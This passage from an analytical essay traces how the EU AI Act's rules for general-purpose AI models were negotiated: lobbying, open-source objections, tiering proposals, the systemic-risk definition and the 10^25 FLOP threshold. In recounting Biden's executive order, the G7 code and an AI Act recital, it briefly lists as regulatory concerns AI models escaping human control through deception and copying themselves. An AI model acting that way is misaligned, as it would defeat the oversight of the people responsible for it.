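The documents show that OpenAI asked for these changes, but not that its requests caused them. Voss had his own objections to the text-generator entry, and the MEPs replaced it with developer duties that OpenAI is not reported to have requested. But by June 2023 OpenAI was content with the result, and a spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had supported the separate category for foundation models.

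In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Congress for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Later that month he said in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, a threat he soon withdrew. These positions do not necessarily conflict, because a licence for the most powerful systems would mainly affect future systems from OpenAI and a few rivals, whereas a high-risk classification would have covered products OpenAI was already selling.

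### Duties that volunteers could not meet

Open-source developers made the most detailed objections. On 26 July, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, GitHub, LAION, Creative Commons and Open Future published a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Open Future said the Parliament's rules for foundation models had prompted the paper. The organisations counted several hundred openly available models that met the Parliament's definition of a foundation model.

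They accepted duties on documentation, data and risk, but identified four problems with the rest of Article 28b:

- A quality management system needs a final product to aim at and staff who know the law. A typical volunteer project has neither.
- Open projects usually train on borrowed computers, and only the owner of the computers can measure the energy use accurately.
- A loose group of researchers may have dissolved long before the ten years for keeping documentation are over. EleutherAI itself existed for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.
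- A regulator might require a project to hire outside auditors, which is expensive.

The fear about auditors looks exaggerated, because the Parliament mentioned independent experts only as an example, and anyone can examine an open model without a contract. The ten-year archive is a real problem, but a group that can train a large language model can probably also keep a document on a public server. The objection to the quality management system is stronger, because such a system suits a company with a product and a compliance department but makes very little sense for a group of 20 people who met online.

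The 12 requirements scored in the Stanford study did not include quality management or the archive, so BLOOM's high score does not refute any of this. BigScience was also unusually well supported, with more than 1,200 researchers and time on a French public supercomputer.

The Parliament's text also contradicted itself on open source. Its recitals exempted open-source components that are not sold, and stated that sharing a component in a public repository does not count as putting it on the market, but Article 2 denied foundation models the exemption. In *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, GitHub warned that the Act might treat projects early in the supply chain as commercial products.

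The organisations argued that openness makes AI safer, citing the app Lensa, which turned users' photographs into illustrations but produced sexualised images of women. Because the underlying image generator used a public dataset, a reporter could search it and find pictures that encouraged this behaviour. With a closed model, she would have had to ask the company. Such scrutiny helps less against deliberate misuse, since someone who downloads an open model to write malicious code can also remove its safeguards.

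They proposed dividing Article 28b. Every foundation model in service would need a risk assessment, data governance and documentation, and generative models would keep their extra duties. The other requirements, including predictability and corrigibility, would apply only to models that a company deployed commercially or that passed a threshold. The AI Office would set the threshold and review it periodically.

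### Compute, users or openness

On 27 September, The Future Society, a think tank working on AI governance, published a fuller scheme in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023). The paper divides the field into generative AI systems, ordinary general-purpose models ("Type I") and cutting-edge ones ("Type II"). The few duties on generative systems would have applied to more than 400 providers, the Type I duties to about 14, and the full list, for Type II, to about ten. Because six companies made both types of model, the rules on models would have covered only about 18 providers.

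The two types differ in how general their capabilities are, which The Future Society thought predicted their risk quite well. Since generality is hard to measure directly, training compute would serve as a proxy until someone found a better test. A company knows in advance how much compute it will use because computing is one of its main costs.

The Commission also suggested two tiers, orally, at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October. Under its suggestion, all foundation models would follow good practice on documentation and testing, while models with "significant impact" might also need outside audits. This account is third-hand, since Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) quotes a newsletter quoting the French outlet Contexte. One official told Contexte that "size could be a criterion".

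Spain, which held the Council Presidency, circulated its own paper on 17 October, according to Euractiv. The details here come from *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a critical joint statement by the European AI Forum, Aleph Alpha and two other AI companies. Spain proposed some transparency duties for all foundation models and more for "very capable" ones, identified by training compute. Further duties would apply to general-purpose systems with many registered business or private users.

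The European AI Forum rejected compute as a criterion and proposed distinguishing between open and closed models. A developer that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations. A developer that kept these secret would need external red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards.

| Date | Proposal | Test for the heavier duties | Reason |
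|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | Bommasani and colleagues | Influence of the provider | Spares smaller companies |
| 26 July | EleutherAI and others | Commercial deployment, or a threshold set by the AI Office | Volunteers cannot meet every duty |
| 27 September | The Future Society | Generality, estimated from training compute | More general models pose more severe risks |
| 2–3 October | Commission | "Significant impact", perhaps measured by size | A compromise between the institutions |
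| 17 October | Spanish Presidency | Training compute for models, number of users for systems | Singles out very capable models and widely used systems |
| 24 October | European AI Forum | Secrecy | Outsiders cannot assess what they cannot see |

Counting users, as the Digital Services Act does, helps identify harms from mass use but misses a dangerous model that few people use yet. Training compute can point to such a model before its release. A July policy brief from the Berlin think tank interface had linked the risks of foundation models to both their growing capabilities and the scale of their deployment. Spain used both measures, so it did not have to choose between the two kinds of risk.

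The European AI Forum claimed that compute had no correlation with capabilities, which is too strong. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute correlates with capabilities and risks, and that it is the best available first filter because companies can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. The Forum did not seem to know the measure well. It defined FLOPS as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed rather than the amount of computation used in training, and associated them with CPUs, although companies train large models mostly on GPUs. The Forum was right that any fixed number would need constant updating, and the paper also calls compute an imperfect proxy.

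Secrecy is a worse test for extreme risks than for bias or hidden training data, because publishing a model also gives it to people who want to misuse it. The proposal would have made more sense if bias and hidden training data had been the only concerns. Aleph Alpha would also have had to become much more open to qualify for the lighter rules, given its score in the Stanford study.

Just before the negotiators met on 24 October, one of the rapporteurs told Fleming-Jones (2023), in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*, that foundation models were still among the main disputes. At the meeting, the two sides moved towards tiers and the Parliament abandoned its plan for uniform rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*. The stricter rules would mostly affect companies from outside Europe, which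 probably made them easier to accept.

### Extinction enters official language

Political leaders had begun to speak publicly about catastrophe while the negotiators discussed audits and thresholds. In her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement of 30 May in full. She said that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated, and asked for the AI Act to be adopted quickly and for an international panel of AI experts like the one on climate change.

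The head of the Commission took a notably different tone from Benifei, who had dismissed "apocalyptic scenarios" two months earlier. But she did not propose a rule to prevent extinction. In the same part of the speech she offered European start-ups the use of public supercomputers to train their models, which suggests she was at least as worried about Europe falling behind.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October was more specific. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or escaping human control through deception. Companies developing such models had to tell the government their training plans, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected the finished model from theft.

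Until officials wrote a better technical definition, the order's reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Probably no model then on the market had reached that figure. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, so the order covered specialised biological models that the Parliament's definition would have left out. It required reports but did not stop companies from releasing models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

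The G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on the same day. They asked companies to test whether their models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, copy themselves or train other models, and to test for bias and disinformation. CERRE (2023), a Brussels think tank, had advised the G7 to concentrate on high-risk applications and keep the duties limited. The code instead covered developers of the most advanced systems, regardless of how customers used those systems.

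Two days later, at a summit in Bletchley Park, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy, but did not commit the signatories to any particular rule. In April, the 12 MEPs had asked von der Leyen and Biden to convene a global summit, but Britain organised it instead.

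The most important result of the Bletchley summit for the EU's text may have been a definition of frontier AI. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a paper for the summit, defines it as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. The final AI Act defines high-impact capabilities in almost the same words. A relative definition does not go out of date as a fixed number does, but a model can leave the category without becoming any safer, because others have overtaken it.

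The idea of tiers predates all of these documents. Spain had proposed a compute test two weeks before Biden signed his order, and the Parliament's June text already mentioned thresholds for large training runs. The later documents did make it more respectable to regulate a model for what it might be able to do. IAPP's *EU AI Act negotiations face tight timeline ahead of EU elections* suggests that people may remember that week as a tipping point.

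Spain put its tiers into draft legal text on 5 November. Two days later, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), it proposed that the Commission alone enforce the rules on foundation models and have the power to demand access to a model. The Commission would have to use adversarial testing on the upper tier, which Spain now called "high-impact" models. France and Germany had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, but within two weeks of signing they were among several member states opposing the tiers, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

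## The negotiations that created the systemic-risk tier, November 2023 to March 2024

On 9 November the national experts handling the AI Act met in the Council's telecommunications working party. Some governments spoke against any regulation of foundation models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Spain, which had been negotiating for tiers on the Council's behalf, could no longer be sure the Council wanted them.

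The next day the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting on foundation models because the Spanish Presidency had no clear mandate, as Table.Media reported. Kai Zenner, who was among those who left, says in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he would then have given the Act a 10% chance at most. By the following Wednesday he thought the odds of finishing before the June 2024 European elections were about even.

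The last trilogue of the year was on 6 December, which Tudorache called "the last date". The Council can adopt a law only if at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, support it. France, Germany and Italy had almost half the population and needed only one more government to block the Act.

### Codes of conduct in place of binding duties

On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a "non-paper", or unofficial document that governments use to set out a position. They returned to the principle behind the Commission's 2021 proposal, that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, but for the models underlying those systems they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through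 codes of conduct".

The mandatory part was a model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and limits. The governments' examples of its contents included the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. A public body could write guidelines and check that developers followed them. Companies could report each other's breaches to this body, which would publish suspected breaches.

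There would be no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements without correcting the problem, officials would study the failures and assess the impact of possible remedies, and might then set up a system of sanctions.

If OpenAI had left the results of its bias studies out of a model card and ignored every complaint, it would have faced no penalty until after an observation period of unspecified length and then an impact assessment. By then OpenAI would probably have replaced the model. The proposal would have required some new disclosure, since OpenAI had kept GPT-4's number of parameters secret. But most of what the governments wanted on the card was, by their own account, already common practice in the industry.

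Their best argument was that the law should not impose "un-tested norms". The Parliament had admitted in June that methods for auditing foundation models were still under development, and a bad test is hard to remove once it is written into law. This supports leaving the methods open, as Article 28b had largely done, but it does not justify sparing developers who ignore the rules from penalties.

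The three governments also opposed having two tiers, although the stricter tier would mostly have covered American companies. According to a Reuters report, Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), their reason was that customers might trust smaller European developers less if the rules bound only the big ones. That is plausible, since a hospital might prefer a model that a regulator has checked. But it is an argument for extending binding rules to European companies, and the governments were asking for no binding rules on any developer.

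Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe should not regulate the technology itself if it wanted to be "in the top AI league". Under this approach, the firm with the CV sorter would again have carried all the high-risk duties. It would have had a model card but no legal means of getting anything more from OpenAI.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

France and Germany each had an AI company to protect. Fortune (2023) described the German government as an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch. In France, Mistral AI had put Cédric O, a former minister with access to President Macron, in charge of its EU relations. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* credits him with a key role in turning the French government against rules for foundation models.

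Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the company's case in a public statement, which the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced on 16 November. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," Mensch wrote. He compared language models to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than the language.

The comparison with C works for harms that depend mainly on the user's intentions, such as spam. It is weaker where the user lacks knowledge, because a sufficiently capable language model can write malware for someone who has never learned to code, which C cannot do. Mensch thought that the models' behaviour did not justify changing the law. That was a defensible view of the models of 2023, but the argument for an upper tier was mostly about later ones.

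Mistral's reasons for caring so much about the upper tier are unclear, since it was far too small to be included. It may have expected to grow into the tier, as any company that wants to compete with OpenAI must. It may also have hoped to escape the lighter duties for all models, which the non-paper would have reduced to a model card.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) concludes that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales", and that both companies had privileged access to the highest levels of government. The access is well documented, but it is harder to know how far it changed anyone's mind, because "regulate the use" had been the Commission's own principle in 2021 and many German and French officials may have believed in it anyway.

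The argument about European champions also looked less convincing a few months later. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral had been negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. A start-up that needs enormous computing power has good reasons to make such a deal, but MEPs had heard that lighter rules would help make Europe less dependent on companies like Microsoft.

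### The Parliament's refusal and the scientists' letters

A Parliament official called the non-paper "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The Parliament had already given up its uniform rules in October. If it had also given up binding duties, very little of Article 28b would have remained, and the 12 MEPs who signed the call to action in April would have broken their promise.

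The Parliament had some room to compromise. On 15 November, three days before the non-paper, Benifei said the negotiators could perhaps break the deadlock by leaving the rules on foundation models out of the text and delegating them to a future AI body and implementing acts, though he added that "delegating is not the desired scenario" (Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). He was willing to consider having the detailed rules written later and by others, but he did not suggest making them voluntary.

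Researchers, think tanks and civil society organisations signed an open letter supporting the Spanish approach and asking governments to resist lobbying by large technology companies. They argued that making developers responsible for their models would protect both citizens and the small European firms that build on those models. ALLAI and FLI had been making this value-chain argument since 2022. It was a sensible choice because the three governments had themselves appealed to the interests of European business.

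On 28 November, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government, warning of a "historic failure" (Bareis, in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*). Spain sent the other governments a draft with binding duties the same day, so the letter cannot have shaped that draft, though it may have made the draft a little harder for Germany to reject.

### The Commission's compromise

The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November, the day after the non-paper. It covered "general-purpose AI models", the term that replaced the Parliament's "foundation models". It kept the two tiers, but the upper tier was now for models with "systemic risk". According to *EU AI Legislation*, the Commission combined transparency and risk-mitigation duties with codes of practice for that tier.

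The codes were the concession to France, Germany and Italy, but unlike the codes proposed in the non-paper, they would not replace the law. In the Commission's approach, as the Spanish note of 28 November describes it, the law imposes the duty and the code describes one way to fulfil it. A developer can sign a code that the Commission has approved and use it to demonstrate compliance. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the duty.

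This arrangement answered the non-paper's best objection, because experts could revise a code as testing methods improved, without reopening the law. It also had a drawback, which Taylor Wessing noted in judging that the Commission had kept the tiers but weakened the regulation. When the law states a duty in a single line, the people who write the code decide most of its content, and they may include the companies concerned.

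### Two drafts, eight days apart

The Spanish Presidency sent its version to the member states' ambassadors on 28 November. In this note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Presidency assured them that the text contained "only very limited obligations". For the trilogue of 6 December, the negotiators had a revised text, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, which lists its changes from a second version of the Commission's compromise.

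| Point | Note of 28 November | Draft of 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of high-impact capabilities | More than 10^26 operations in training | More than 10^25 operations in training, counted cumulatively |
| Presumption of market impact | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | None in the article; user numbers become a criterion in an annex |
| Model evaluation | All models | Upper tier only |
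| Adversarial testing | Not mentioned | Upper tier |
| Energy consumption | A possible topic for the codes of practice | Upper tier must report it |
| Risks to assess in the upper tier | Those from release and use | Also those from development |
| When to notify the Commission | Within two weeks of meeting a criterion | Also within two weeks of learning that the model will meet one |
| Marking AI-generated content | A duty on all models | Moved to the Act's general transparency rules |
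| Open-source models | A question to the governments | Exempt from most duties, unless in the upper tier |
| Changing the thresholds | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |

In those eight days, the requirements became stricter for the upper tier and lighter for the lower tier. For developers below the threshold, the most important change was that they no longer had to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, as the November text had required of every developer of a general-purpose model. The December text required them to document their testing and its results, but did not require any particular test.

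The changes on development and notification allowed supervision to begin earlier. Under the November text, a company could have waited until the model had crossed the threshold before telling the Commission, whereas the December text required it to do so within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross it, which can be well before training ends. This was closer to the pause letter's idea of intervening during training than anything in Article 28b, although the Commission gained no power to stop a training run.

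The last row of the table shows who controls future changes. The member states vote on implementing acts, whereas the Commission adopts delegated acts by itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Presidency had written in November that it intended to insist on implementing acts but might have to concede some to the Parliament. It conceded this one, but the governments kept implementing acts for approving a code of practice.

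The draft of 6 December contains a cross-reference error that suggests haste. The November text had three routes into the upper tier: (a) capabilities, (b) market reach and (c) a decision by the AI Office. When the drafters deleted market reach, the AI Office's decision became point (b), but they did not update the references. As a result, the AI Office could designate a model with capabilities or impact equivalent to "points a) and b)", even though (b) was now the designation itself. A later version, Algolia's *Article 52a*, corrects the error and gives the decision to the Commission.

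### Why 10^26 became 10^25

The higher figure appeared in a prominent July 2023 paper on frontier AI, which suggested treating any model trained with more than, "for example", 10^26 operations as potentially dangerous. Kutterer (2024) quotes the paper in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, her account of the negotiations. Biden's executive order used the same figure on 30 October, and the Spanish note followed four weeks later.

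Kutterer reports, citing The Future Society, that negotiators in the trilogue debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. The highest was 100,000 times the lowest, so they were still far from agreeing on what kind of model they had in mind. No public draft explains why they settled on 10^25 or who proposed it, and none of the negotiators seems to have explained it since.

The European Commission later explained the threshold in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025. It wrote that the threshold was there "to capture the most advanced models", which at the time came from "a handful of companies", and estimated that training a model of that size would cost tens of millions of euros. The Commission wrote this 15 months after the deal, so it is evidence of how the Commission understood the threshold, and only indirectly of why the negotiators changed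 it.

The drafts suggest two possible reasons for lowering the threshold. One is that 10^26 operations did not fit the definition of high-impact capabilities, which in both drafts are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The best models on sale in December 2023 met that definition automatically, but as late as May 2024 no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*. The November text therefore presumed high-impact capabilities only in models trained with more compute than any known model. Most outside estimates put GPT-4 above 10^25, so the lower figure brought the presumption into line with the definition.

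The other possible reason is that the negotiators had dropped the user count. Under that criterion, a popular model such as GPT-4 could have entered the upper tier by having 10,000 business users, even if it was well short of 10^26. Without it, a threshold of 10^26 would have left the tier empty until the AI Office designated a model or a company trained a much larger one. The Parliament had just given up uniform rules in exchange for tiers, so it had an obvious interest in making sure the upper tier wasn't empty.

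Both explanations are inferences from the text. Someone may also have proposed a number between the extremes and met no objection. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* now describes the threshold as under review.

The word "cumulative", which the December draft added, closes a loophole. Without it, a developer might have argued that it had trained a model in several stages, none of which exceeded the threshold. (The measure confused even specialists. Agence Europe described 10^25 as a measure of computing speed, the European AI Forum's mistake of October.)

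### "Systemic risk", from banks to platforms to models

The Parliament's June text had mentioned "emerging systemic threats" only in passing. The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces its history in detail. Banking scholars used it for the danger that one failure sets off others. For example, a bank that cannot pay its debts may ruin the banks that lent to it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU wrote the idea into the law on its financial risk board. That law defines systemic risk as a possible breakdown in the financial system that could have "serious negative consequences" for the EU's single market and the wider economy.

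The Digital Services Act of 2022 applied the term to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It does not define systemic risk. It lists four kinds for the companies to assess:

- illegal content
- effects on fundamental rights
- effects on public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, to minors and to people's well-being, including gender-based violence

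In October, a Gulf News report had already compared the negotiators' tiered plan to the Digital Services Act. Kutterer also finds elements of the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies as "gatekeepers". That law allows a company to argue that it should not count as a gatekeeper even though it meets the criteria, and the drafts give model developers a similar right. The figure of 10,000 business users probably also came from the Digital Markets Act, which uses the same number.

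The Spanish note of 28 November defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, with the "potential to cause serious negative impact on products, capital and services" and on society as a whole. The examples are national security, public policy and public health. The definition sounds like financial law. Products, capital and services move freely across borders in the EU's single market, and it is hard to see what serious negative impact a disinformation campaign, for example, would have on "products".

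By 6 December the wording was much closer to the Digital Services Act. The draft now required the risk to have real or "reasonably foreseeable" harmful effects on health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society in general. It added fundamental rights to the list and removed national security. It also required that the effects could spread "at scale across the value chain". This requirement was the closest the definition came to the original financial idea of systemic risk, and to FLI's point of May 2022 that one flaw in a base model could affect hundreds of products.

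The November note had also defined a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and attributed the danger to outputs that "may not be known and understood" when the developer builds and releases the model. This states the argument from unpredictable capabilities more directly than anything in the Parliament's text. The drafters dropped the separate definition in December and instead wrote in a recital that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach.

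The December draft defined a systemic risk as one with a significant impact on the market because of both the model's reach and its foreseeable negative effects, such as those on health or safety. The final Act changed "and" to "or", so the impact can come from either. Under the December wording, the developer of a new model that could help someone make a pathogen but had only 200 customers could have argued that there was no systemic risk because the model had no reach. That argument is much harder to make under the final wording.

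The requirement that a risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities was a bigger problem. Kutterer points out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 lists many risks, from bias to weapons, most of which researchers had already found in smaller models. A literal reading of the definition would exclude nearly all of them. She also calls the definitions circular, because systemic risk depends on high-impact capabilities, which depend on what the most advanced models can do.

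Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read the phrase. Under the strictest, a type of risk counts only if less advanced models do not pose it at all, and almost nothing would qualify. Under the second, a risk counts if the most advanced models pose a much higher level of it. For example, older models could give some help with a chemical weapon, but the risk would still count if the newest ones give much more. The most generous reading includes any risk that arises from a capability of advanced models, such as writing text, even if older models have it too. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the generous reading but think the second fits the Act best.

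On the second reading, discrimination by a popular but outdated model is not a systemic risk, however many people it affects, unless the newest models are significantly worse. This is a strange use of "systemic", since a bank supervisor would worry most about a weakness that every bank shares, even if it is no worse at the largest banks. Hacker and colleagues suggest keeping a broad definition of systemic risk and openly choosing which developers must deal with it, for instance to spare small firms. The Act would have been clearer if the negotiators had done this, but they had very little time in early December.

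### A recital with two kinds of danger

A long recital in the draft of 6 December explains systemic risk. It begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, effects on democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content, then lists conditions that increase the risk, such as a model's autonomy, its access to tools and the possibility of removing its guardrails.

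After that comes a list of risks to which "international approaches" have drawn attention:

- deliberate misuse, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent"
- lower barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
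- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and harm to privacy
- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community

The phrase about control and alignment in this list comes from the Bletchley Declaration, and most of the rest follows the G7's code of conduct of 30 October, in places word for word. The sentence that introduces the list is ungrammatical ("international approaches such have so far identified"), perhaps because an earlier version named these documents.

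Borrowing the G7's list made it easier to get these risks into the text. France, Germany and Italy are G7 members, and their own non-paper had proposed that codes of conduct follow the G7 principles, so they could hardly object to a list they had approved a month before. Borrowing also spared the MEPs an argument about whether a loss of control was a serious possibility, because the recital only records that international approaches had identified a need to pay attention to it.

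The Parliament's June text on foundation models addressed control with only one ambiguous word, "corrigibility", and did not mention weapons. Six months later the draft explicitly mentioned control, weapons and self-replication. This change was the clearest effect of the arguments about catastrophe on the text, and it came through that autumn's diplomacy.

The article on the upper tier requires developers to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" without naming any, so a regulator will look at the recital to interpret the term. A company that tested its model only for bias would have difficulty explaining why it had ignored biological weapons, and a company that tested only for weapons would, at least on paper, have the same difficulty with bias.

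The recital lists both bias and nerve agents because different people wanted each of them there. It is easy to argue that help with a biological weapon is a risk specific to the most capable models, as the definition requires, but much harder to argue this for discrimination against job applicants, which needs no advanced model. The recital therefore includes some risks that a strict reading of the definition would exclude, and it does not explain how to resolve the conflict.

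### The December deal and the fate of Article 28b

The final trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December and ran for 22 hours before the negotiators took a break. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that they had provisional terms on general-purpose AI by early Thursday. The issue had nearly destroyed the talks in November, but it was one of the first they settled. They met again on Friday, mostly to discuss police use of facial recognition and other security questions, and announced a deal shortly before midnight, after more than 37 hours of negotiation in total.

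Agence Europe thought that the Parliament's approach had prevailed on models and the Council's on security. The two institutions could have traded one for the other, though no public record shows that they did. Tudorache had said in November that foundation models, facial recognition and enforcement were "interlinked" and that the negotiators had to solve them in parallel.

The user count partly survived in the new annex of criteria for designating a model, which included the number of business users and parameters, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). In the final Act, recital 111 still treats "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as a separate ground for the upper tier (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*), although the article no longer does.

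Officials worked on the wording until February, and the Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 (corpwatchers.eu's *Trojan horses*). The table traces each duty from the Parliament's Article 28b to the final law, where Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models and Article 55 adds duties for the systemic-risk tier.

| Duty in Article 28b, June 2023 | Who has it in the final law | What it became |
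|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and information for downstream firms | All, except open-source models outside the upper tier | Largely the same |
| Summary of copyrighted training data | All | A summary of all training content, plus a policy for complying with copyright law |
| Identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Upper tier | Assess and mitigate systemic risks only |
| Evaluation and extensive testing | Upper tier | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing |
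| Cybersecurity | Upper tier | Protection of the model and of the computers it runs on |
| Registration in a public database | Upper tier | Notification to the Commission, which publishes a list |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Moved | Part of the Act's general transparency rules |
| Reduce energy use | Nobody | Developers only document consumption |
| Data governance | Nobody | Developers only describe their training data |
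| Safeguards against illegal content | Nobody | The recital lists such content as a possible systemic risk |
| Predictability, interpretability, corrigibility and appropriate performance | Nobody | Gone |
| Record of risks that the developer cannot reduce | Nobody | Gone as a separate duty |
| Quality management system | Nobody | Gone |
| Keep documentation for ten years | No longer a duty of developers | Survives for the EU representatives of foreign developers |

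The open-source developers who had written to the negotiators in July got most of what they wanted. Two of their main complaints had been about the quality management system and the ten-year archive. A volunteer project below the threshold now has to do little more than respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data.

Developers in the upper tier must also track serious incidents and report them to the Commission without undue delay, which Article 28b had not required.

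The loss of data governance is harder to defend, because the value-chain argument was strongest there. Under the final law, the firm with the CV sorter learns more about OpenAI's model than it would have in 2021, but no clause requires a developer to check its sources for bias unless the bias amounts to a systemic risk. Article 28b had also mentioned independent experts, though only as an example. Neither the December draft nor the Commission's summary of the final duties requires a developer to let outsiders test its model.

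A company below the threshold, such as Mistral in 2023, was left with mostly documentation duties. These are fairly close to the model cards that France, Germany and Italy had proposed, and a footnote in both drafts asks for a recital on using model cards to comply. The main difference is that a company that ignores these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. "In its final form, the AI Act is perfectly manageable for us," Mensch told *Le Monde*, in an interview that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes.

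## How the 10^25 FLOP presumption works and how it has held up

Articles 51 and 52 of the final law determine which models are in the upper tier, and in practice this depends mostly on whether a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

### Into the tier by capability or by decision

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in the tier if suitable technical tools and methods show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

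The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total to train it, and it is up to the developer to argue otherwise. The Act uses this presumption instead of naming the tools for assessing capabilities or specifying how close a model must come to the best models.

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still qualify as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but without an official benchmark its developer can hardly tell whether it does. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) predicted that the threshold would matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff in the relevant article of the Act.

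Suppose a company plans to spend 3 × 10^25 operations on training a new model. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. This company would probably know before training began. If it doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission finds out another way, the Commission may place the model in the systemic-risk tier itself.

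With its notification, the company may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The company must supply the evidence, and if the Commission finds it insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the argument should be about what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A company might therefore succeed if its model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations but performs poorly, though probably not if it only promises to sell the model to careful customers.

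For models below the threshold, the Commission can use the second route. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. In either case it has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time or energy use
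- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- results on benchmarks, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The threshold of 10,000 business users is what remains of the Spanish draft's test for market impact. Meeting it establishes only that the model has a wide reach, and the Commission must still weigh the other criteria.

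A developer whose model the Commission has designated for the systemic-risk tier can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 describes no such procedure for a model that entered the tier through the presumption. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the models in the tier while protecting trade secrets.

Finally, the Commission must change the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require a change, but does not specify whether the figure should then go up or down.

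### Counting the operations

For most language models, anyone who knows the size of the model and of its training data can estimate the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. When a model processes a token during training, it uses each parameter in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, so only those count.

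| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
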